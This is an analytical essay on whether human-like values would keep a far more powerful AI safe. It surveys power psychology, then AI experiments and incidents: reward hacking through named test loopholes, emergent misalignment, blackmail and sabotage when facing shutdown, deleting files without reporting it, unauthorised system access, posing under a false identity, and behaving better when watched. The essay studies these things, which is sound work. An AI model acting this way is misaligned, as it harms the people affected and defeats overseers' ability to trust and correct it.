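Yudkowsky has argued that an AI with slightly wrong values would create a worthless future if it pursued them hard enough, which is an extreme case of Goodhart's law. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that this argument, as stated, also applies to people. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible and someone who wants as little suffering as possible could run a hospital together for years without a serious quarrel. With unlimited power, the first might fill the galaxies with blissful minds, while the second might prefer to leave the galaxies empty.

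Carlsmith thinks a great many people would do far better than an indifferent AI, and he doesn't conclude that most would be as bad as one. He suggests that people live together tolerably well partly because of shared norms and partly because checks and balances keep them from finding out what their neighbours would do as dictators. If so, human coexistence is weaker evidence of good values than it seems.

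A commenter thought this line of argument could go too far. If every new agent with different values made the world worse for those already in it, population growth would be bad for everyone. Yet the commenter doubted that life would be better, even selfishly, on an Earth with 800 million people instead of 8 billion. That is a good reason not to fear different values in themselves. But each of the 8 billion has little power over the rest, and the commenter granted that things could go badly if AIs were warlike or formed a natural alliance against humans.

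### Does power corrupt?

One way to learn how greater power affects people's values is to study people who have gained some. *Out of Control!?* sums up earlier research in which people who felt powerful empathised less with others and were less likely to follow prevailing norms. *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, a forum digest of such research, adds that powerful people lie without showing stress. Later studies suggested that power mostly amplifies tendencies people already have. In one by Wisse and Rus, people who felt powerful behaved worse when they thought of themselves as individuals than when they thought of themselves in relation to others.

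At least one of the corrupting effects has shrunk as researchers repeated the test. *When those who know do share* (2019) examined whether people with power keep useful information from their group. The middle columns below show how many important pieces of information people shared, on average, when they had been told to concentrate on the task:

| People tested | Shared with low power | Shared with high power | Size of the corrupting effect (*r*) |
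|---|---|---|---|
| 127 | 1.71 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 123 | 1.62 | 1.15 | 0.14 |
| 185 | 1.71 | 1.37 | 0.09 |

An *r* of 0.24 means the effect accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in sharing, and an *r* of 0.09 means less than 1 per cent. In the last experiment, people whose goal was to help the group shared 2.06 pieces whether they had power or not. The paper concludes that power does not undermine sharing.

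*Beyond Trolleyology* describes opposing predictions about how power affects moral judgement. Some psychologists expect powerful people to care more about rules, because rules protect their position. Others expect power to make people think more abstractly, and therefore care more about outcomes.

People may also act differently depending on who is watching. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game*, showed 140 people either a film chosen to arouse a desire for power or a documentary about China. They then divided some money between themselves and a girl in need. Whether the desire for power made them more generous depended on whether an experimenter was present. Asking powerful people about their motives wouldn't help much either. *Power shapes power construal* found that they tend to describe power as a means of helping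 others, and it traces this to their sense of entitlement.

So the laboratory evidence doesn't support a simple rule that power corrupts. It also covers only very small amounts of power. A volunteer who plays the boss for an hour can't escape the law or silence a critic, and loses the role when the experiment ends.

### What rulers show

Dictators have had far more power, but they are not a random sample of humanity. The political scientist Brian Klaas argues in The Art of Manliness' *How Power Corrupts* that corrupt people are more likely to seek power. Dorf (2016) reports in *Avoiding the Perils of Power* that the psychologist Dacher Keltner thinks considerate people are more likely to gain power, at least where institutions work well.

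Both effects could be large. Suppose that 10 people in 100 would abuse high office and are five times as likely as the rest to seek it. They would then make up 36 per cent of the candidates. If voters were three times as likely to choose any given decent candidate as any given bad one, bad people would make up only 16 per cent of office-holders. Power wouldn't have changed anybody in either case, so we can't tell how often power corrupts by counting the rulers who abuse their office.

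An evolutionary explanation of corruption would be more worrying for AI than selection of this kind. A young rebel, for example, might sincerely believe that the old chief is ruining the tribe and that he would rule for everyone's benefit. His sincerity wins him more followers than pretending would, because people are not perfect liars. Once he is chief, he enjoys power, and it seems fair to him to take several wives and give his children more of the meat. Men like him would have left many descendants, so selection could have favoured the whole pattern without any of them planning it. An AI with a similar hidden tendency would pass every interview about its goals while answering honestly, because it wouldn't know what it would want once it had power.

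One problem with this story is that bands of hunter-gatherers tend to stop any one man from rising far above the others, so selection may have had few chiefs to act on. One reader objected that Hitler and Stalin used their power mainly to get more of it and to hurt their enemies, and used it surprisingly little for the pleasures the story predicts. Another suggested that Stalin might have approved of sending opponents to labour camps long before he could do it, in which case power only let him act on an ideal that was harmful from the start.

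Some rulers have resisted the temptations of power. George Washington, for example, gave it up when he might have kept it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed fairly sane and humble while holding a great deal of power in Singapore for 30 years. These cases show that human values can survive a large increase in power, but not that they usually do. Both men also still depended on the cooperation of other people.

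### The restraints around people

People trust others with their money, health and children every day, usually without serious harm. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute, attributes this partly to social norms and institutions that don't restrain AI agents. For example, a dishonest accountant may lose her licence, her friends and her liberty, but an AI agent has no friends to lose and a prison sentence would mean nothing to it.

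Human supervision has to do more of the work instead, and Voudouris and colleagues list five weaknesses in it:

- People's judgements are biased and change with the context.
- People disagree about values.
- They can pay attention to only so much.
- They are poor at reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.
- They can't check work that is beyond their expertise.

More power would make several of these worse, since a more capable AI produces more work and harder work.

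One answer, from *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), is that the norms that bind people, companies and governments extend to the AI systems they operate. If a bank's software cheats customers, a court can fine the bank, which gives the bank a reason to fix the software. But such penalties would not restrain an AI that its operator could no longer correct.

*Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) proposes building institutions for the AIs themselves, with boundaries, rules and feedback, as civilisations have done to govern self-interested people. It treats alignment as something to manage continuously, through a system that will be imperfect but correctable. This is sensible while humans can still make the corrections. But human institutions work partly because no member is stronger than all the others together, and a sharp left turn might produce an agent that is. Carlsmith says in his essay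 that goodness needs some power of its own, at least enough to protect itself.

### What would have to hold in a stronger agent

If outside restraints stopped working, an agent's own motives would have to keep people safe. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic, lists four that bear on whether an AI goes rogue, for instance by resisting shutdown or seizing power. They are how much it wants what the power would bring (*A*), how much it dislikes failing (*F*), how averse it is to the act itself (*I*), and how satisfied it is with its best legitimate option (*S*). Carlsmith doesn't combine them in a formula, but in a simple version, an agent whose chance of success is *p* makes the attempt if

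*pA* − (1 − *p*)*F* − *I* > *S*

Suppose *A* is 100, *F* is 200, *I* is 30 and *S* is 20. With an even chance of success, the left side is 50 − 100 − 30, or −80, so the agent behaves. At 90 per cent it is 90 − 20 − 30, or 40, so the agent makes its attempt, even though its values haven't changed. If *I* were 90, the left side would be only 10 even when success was certain, which is less than *S*, so the agent would never try.

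The fear of failure thus protects people only from weak agents. Human-like values would stay safe in a far stronger agent only if the agent's aversion to the act outweighed everything it could gain, even if nobody could catch or punish it. *A* may also grow as the agent discovers more uses for power, so an aversion that was once strong enough might not remain so.

Byrnes debates with himself what kind of motive lies behind human honesty. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed, which sounds like fear of failure. But he feels this even when the other person wouldn't much mind the lie, and he readily annoys people by disagreeing with them in public when he is sure he is right. He decides that he is mainly protecting his pride in being honest. He then objects, more pessimistically, that this pride may need occasional contact with people who could really catch him,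 since people seem to go badly wrong when they are isolated or have unchecked power. He concludes that some motives survive extreme differences in power, but arise only in certain conditions.

Carlsmith thinks an AI's values need not be exactly human. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. Honest people also disagree about odd cases, and we don't usually expect them to become dishonest. An AI that only has to recognise and reject attempts to seize power can probably tolerate more error in its values than one we would have to trust as a dictator to remake the world according to them.

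It still requires the aversion to cover the right acts. An AI that refused to lie might find a way to take over without lying. Byrnes's pessimist imagines an AI that wants everyone to feel blissful but also respects society's norms, and so gradually shifts those norms until people accept what they would once have rejected. The optimist replies that a far-sighted AI would notice what it was doing and disapprove. That would work only if the AI's respect for people's wishes applied to how it influences those wishes, as well as to each separate action.

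One reader of Carlsmith's essay doubted that present methods would instil such an aversion deeply. People's scruples are closely tied to how they see themselves, which shapes their plans from the start. Developers mostly train an AI to get results, so its scruples might be superficial, and a clever planner would treat them as one more obstacle.

Finally, the agent's values would have to stay fixed in some respects and open in others. Byrnes calls this the value drift dilemma. If developers lock in today's values, the AI can't learn from moral mistakes we haven't noticed, and its fixed rules may make no sense in a world it has transformed. If they leave the values open, nobody can predict what it will want after thinking for a thousand years. Humans have never had to solve this problem, because no generation has been able to keep its power and impose its values on all later ones.

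## What do tests on trained AI systems add to the analogies?

Researchers once compared AI with evolution and childhood partly because they had little AI to study. Now they can train a model, put it in a new situation and watch what it does. A 2026 essay argues that results from such tests have made the evolution argument useless as evidence. The author compares relying on it today to estimating the deaths in a particular war from the average of all past wars, when almost any fact about that war would be a better guide. The author grants that broad analogies were a reasonable part of a best guess in 2005.

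The author also admits that an analogy with animals misled them. In 2015 they expected any remotely intelligent AI to have goals that were easy to observe, because intelligent animals do. Chatbots then learned to hold intelligent conversations with hardly any sign of pursuing a goal.

This is persuasive about systems that people can test. But a sharp left turn would produce far more capable AIs, so present models are also an analogy for them, though a much closer one than foxes or children.

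### Agents that ran past the coin

The maze with the red doors was a thought experiment. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, reported real cases of the same failure. In one, agents learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of each level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

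This result favours the evolution argument, because the agents kept their skill but pursued something other than what their training rewarded. It also provides an example from AI, so people making the argument no longer need to cite contraception. But running to the end of a level may be closer to a habit than to a value, and more varied training helped the agents learn to go for the coin.

Varying the levels can fail if the informative ones are rare. Suppose the coin is at the end of the level in 99 levels out of 100 and somewhere else in the other one. An agent that always runs to the end will collect 99 per cent of the coins, so its average score is barely worse than that of an agent that pursues the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses regret instead of average score. Regret is the gap between an agent's score in a level and the best possible score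 there. An agent that always runs to the end has the maximum possible regret in the one unusual level.

The paper proves that agents trained to nearly perfect average performance can still have the wrong goal, whereas agents trained to keep their worst regret nearly as small as possible cannot. In simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods resisted the problem better, though they didn't always find the ideal agent. Neither approach would help if the coin never moved during training. Human evolution had a similar gap, since our ancestors never encountered sperm banks.

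### When bad behaviour spreads

Language models can generalise much more broadly than these agents. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. (Fine-tuning is further training on a fairly small set of examples.)

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar without training a model on bad examples. They rewarded models for passing tests on programming problems, and the models learned reward hacking, which means earning the reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. The models then misbehaved in other situations. When the instructions said that hacking was acceptable, the models still hacked but misbehaved much less elsewhere. Having permission may have kept them from learning to see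 themselves as bad, much as a boy can bluff at poker without becoming a liar.

Outsiders could not inspect Anthropic's models or training, so Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) repeated the work on models that anyone can download. Their paper, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describes three loopholes they left open. A model could make every comparison come out as "equal", end the program before the tests ran, or rewrite the test report to say "passed". Some models were given instructions that described these tricks and said not to use them. Others learned about the tricks from about 70,000 invented articles and blog posts.

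Most of the models learned to hack, but their other misconduct varied a great deal:

| Model | Where it learned of the tricks | Overall misconduct | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | Instructions | 4.1% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B | Instructions | 4.0% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Instructions | 6.4% | 27% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Articles | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 7B, first run | Articles | 12.8% | 65% |

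One test, which gave the model a chance to frame a colleague, accounts for most of the misconduct in the Olmo models. Golechha and colleagues also found that the original scoring counted gibberish and confusion as misconduct, so they used a stricter judge. Even so, a version of the smaller Olmo model that had no loopholes to exploit drifted slightly towards misconduct as well. When they repeated Betley's insecure-code experiment, misconduct rose by only about 4 percentage points.

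Golechha and colleagues couldn't clearly reproduce the effect of permission either. They tried six endings to the instructions, and on two of the tests misconduct was highest when the model was told it could hack. So misconduct does spread, but not reliably, and the benefit of permission may depend on details of Anthropic's models. The researchers suspect that weaker models don't associate hacking with wrongdoing as strongly as Claude does.

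*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the idea that the earlier model matters. It found that emergent misalignment was broad but uneven, and that the model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted which questions would get misaligned answers.

These experiments support both readings. Rewarding models for passing tests led them to cheat, which fits the evolution argument. But the cheating then affected other behaviour that nobody had rewarded, as if training had changed something like the models' character. This is closer to the developmental reading, but it gives developers hope only if good behaviour spreads as readily as bad.

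Golechha and colleagues also tested a safeguard that Simplicia relied on in Davis's dialogue, a penalty for straying from what the model would have written before this training. In some runs, models with a larger penalty still learned to hack, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. The tests also detected less misconduct by these models elsewhere, though they may have missed some. The comparison involves very few runs, but it is a reason not to treat closeness to the original model as proof that training hasn't changed a model's motives.

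### Teaching the reasons

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, chose two values in advance and tried to produce each in a small model. They fine-tuned two copies of the model on the same conversations about cheese, in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. These preferences might reflect a liking for cheap things, for American things, or just for those cheeses.

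Before this fine-tuning, each copy had read a different set of documents. One set attributed the preferences to valuing affordability, and the other to attachment to America. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second gave more pro-American answers to questions about politics and culture. Like the agent in the maze, both had learned from ambiguous examples, but here the designers had supplied the interpretation. This is good evidence for the developmental reading, and for choice in particular, although a model can state a liking for cheap clothes without giving anything up.

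Li and colleagues then tried a harder case, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning used only simple conversations.

| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the added training | 68% | 54% |
| Good examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
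| Explanatory documents, then good examples | 5% | 7% |

The situation was unfamiliar, but the subject was partly familiar because the documents discussed why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends may not justify bad means. With far more examples, the method in the middle row also brought Qwen3-32B close to zero, so we can't tell from this test which method would work better on harder problems.

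Explaining rules also seemed to make them harder to misuse. After training on five rules without explanations, one model misused its own safety policies to justify harm in 20 per cent of cases. Adding many more detailed rules reduced this to 12 per cent, and explaining the purpose of the original five reduced it to 2 per cent.

Anthropic has used related methods on Claude. In earlier tests, models facing shutdown had the chance to blackmail an engineer, and *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of cases. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a blackmail rate of zero on these tests. Some of that improvement came from training on situations like the test, so the score alone is weak evidence of better values.

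*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) gives a longer account and is more informative because it compares kinds of training. The figures below are averages over three tests, in which Claude Sonnet 4 could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Added training | Amount of text (tokens) | Harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar temptations, which the model resists | 30 million | 15% |
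| The same, with the model explaining its values | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same explanations | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the best evidence that training can teach something general. In those conversations, a user is tempted to break a norm for a reasonable purpose, and Claude gives advice that follows its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to behave. Claude itself is not tempted, yet this training worked as well as a much larger set of examples close to the test, and it did better on a broader assessment of misconduct. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate of harmful behaviour was 19 per cent.

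In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution, mixed with fiction about admirable AIs, also reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think the model had been reverting to the behaviour of the dramatic AIs it had read about. In one of their tests, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude.

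Some evidence also suggests that a model can learn what Claude values without fully adopting those values. After training on the constitution, models gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed, and this difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. It doesn't prove that the values were superficial, since the models' behaviour also improved, but pessimists worry about this kind of gap between knowing values and caring about them.

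Kutasov and colleagues tested whether good conduct persists by giving models further reinforcement learning. Models that behaved better before this training still behaved better after it. However, the training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it did not push the models away from what they had learned. Training that encourages cheating would be a much harder test of whether values last, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat under those conditions.

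A model can also do well on tests of one kind of temptation and still misbehave when faced with another. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers.

### How often do current models cheat?

Training increasingly rewards results, so if the evolution argument is right, we should expect a good deal of cheating. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security startup Gray Swan, measures how often models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting this.

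The table combines Gray Swan's published figures with others from its test that appear in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
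| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All these companies combine text prediction with reinforcement learning, yet their models' cheating rates differ nearly eightyfold. So selecting for results doesn't lead to a fixed rate of cheating, and developers seem able to reduce it greatly. This supports the view that training can steer conduct, but low rates don't show why the best models behave well. They might care about doing honest work, or they might have learned which kinds of cheating people catch.

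The rates also depend heavily on the task. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges each. When the instructions didn't mention cheating, the models cheated in 33 per cent of attempts, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. A stern warning that listed forbidden methods reduced this to 8.5 per cent. But four models cheated more under stricter instructions, and the others partly switched from searching the web to probing the computers that ran the test. This resembles the pessimists' picture of a planner that treats a rule as one more obstacle. Kouremetis published these results in July, so they don't cover the newest models in the table.

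Every frontier model that UK AISI tested tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating, and it regards its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them anyway. Such a model has the concept of a rule, and understanding the rules better would not be enough to stop it from breaking them.

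It is uncertain how much a model's minor cheating reveals about how it would behave when more is at stake. Cawley (2026) reports the view stated in the title *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Anthropic's experiments support this view, since hacking led to worse behaviour in them, but the results from open models support it only weakly. AISI makes the simpler point, also reported by The Decoder, that more capable models could do more damage when they cheat, and hide it better, even if they cheat no more often.

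### Cheating in company

Most tests examine one model at a time, but companies increasingly run agents in groups. In November 2026 Newsroom America reported on Harvard-affiliated research in which 94 per cent of AI coding agents broke the rules after seeing a colleague's shortcut accepted, compared with 4 per cent of agents that saw only legitimate work.

In one way this fits the developmental reading, since people also learn norms from those around them. But it counts against persistence, because most of the agents changed their behaviour after seeing what another agent got away with. A model's record when it works alone may therefore be a poor guide to how a thousand copies would behave together.

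Some AI agents object when others cheat. tbreak describes a group of Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs. After 37 genuine solutions, one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader, and the trick helped to clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. But about 24 per cent of the agents acted as whistleblowers. They checked the false proofs, warned others, refused to take part or filed complaints, though they could not stop the cheating. Agents built by one company can evidently respond differently to the same chance to cheat, so copies might sometimes restrain each other if people gave them the power to.

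Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that nobody yet knows how strongly bad behaviour spreads outside experiments. In one incident, agents shared tricks on a message board, but they probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

Models have also misbehaved outside their tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that released models have, as is usual in cybersecurity evaluations. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. Anthropic has also published examples of unintended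 actions during its evaluations and internal use of Claude.

The four incidents fit the evolution argument only loosely. A person who uses contraception is pursuing something other than reproduction, whereas Claude was apparently pursuing the task it had been given, in what it had been told was a simulation. The incidents are better evidence that developers can be mistaken about the conditions under which they are testing an AI.

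### High scores and good intentions

Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings, explained his alarm to an audience in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he thinks AIs may well take control from humans within three years. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as they can. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he put the risk for the next year alone at about 10 per cent.

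His reason resembles the evolution argument but doesn't depend on evolution. Training rewards a model for scoring well, not for sincerely wanting to help, and models are learning to exploit the scoring. *Sock puppets* (Field, 2026) recounts an example he gave from an AISI test. A Claude agent posted malicious code online to complete a challenge, and when the software's maintainer got in its way, it hid the evidence. It then posed as an ordinary user under a second identity to persuade the maintainer that its request was reasonable.

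In one form of this problem, which OpenAI calls reward-seeking, a model infers what its grader is like and does what it predicts the grader will reward. It might seek approval for its own sake, or to avoid being modified so that it can pursue some other goal later. In either case, it could behave perfectly whenever it expected a competent grader.

Kutasov and colleagues find recent models more encouraging. They think that teaching Claude principles and explaining the reasons for them has made it far safer, and they expect these methods to keep working as companies apply them on a larger scale. They also say that aligning superintelligent AI remains an unsolved problem and that their tests can't rule out catastrophic behaviour. Most of them work for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, but their experiments do support the claim that the methods made Claude safer. Their optimism about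 future models is a forecast, as is Christiano's alarm.

The low cheating rates of the newest models count against the simple claim that rewarding high scores must make models worse. They are less reassuring about very capable AIs. If an AI carried out a million tasks a day and cheated in 0.8 per cent of them, it would cheat 8,000 times a day, and the consequences would depend on what it was able to do. Tests on models that people can still switch off and retrain also don't show directly how those models would treat people who could no longer do so.

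Researchers can at least check whether good behaviour depends on being watched. Golechha and colleagues took a model that had learned to hack and added different sentences to its instructions. Telling the model that it was being evaluated reduced its misconduct more than telling it to act ethically did. The effect was small, and they tested only two models. But a model that behaved well only because it expected to be checked would pass every test it recognised as a test. Its developers could learn what it valued only from how it behaved when it believed nobody was watching.
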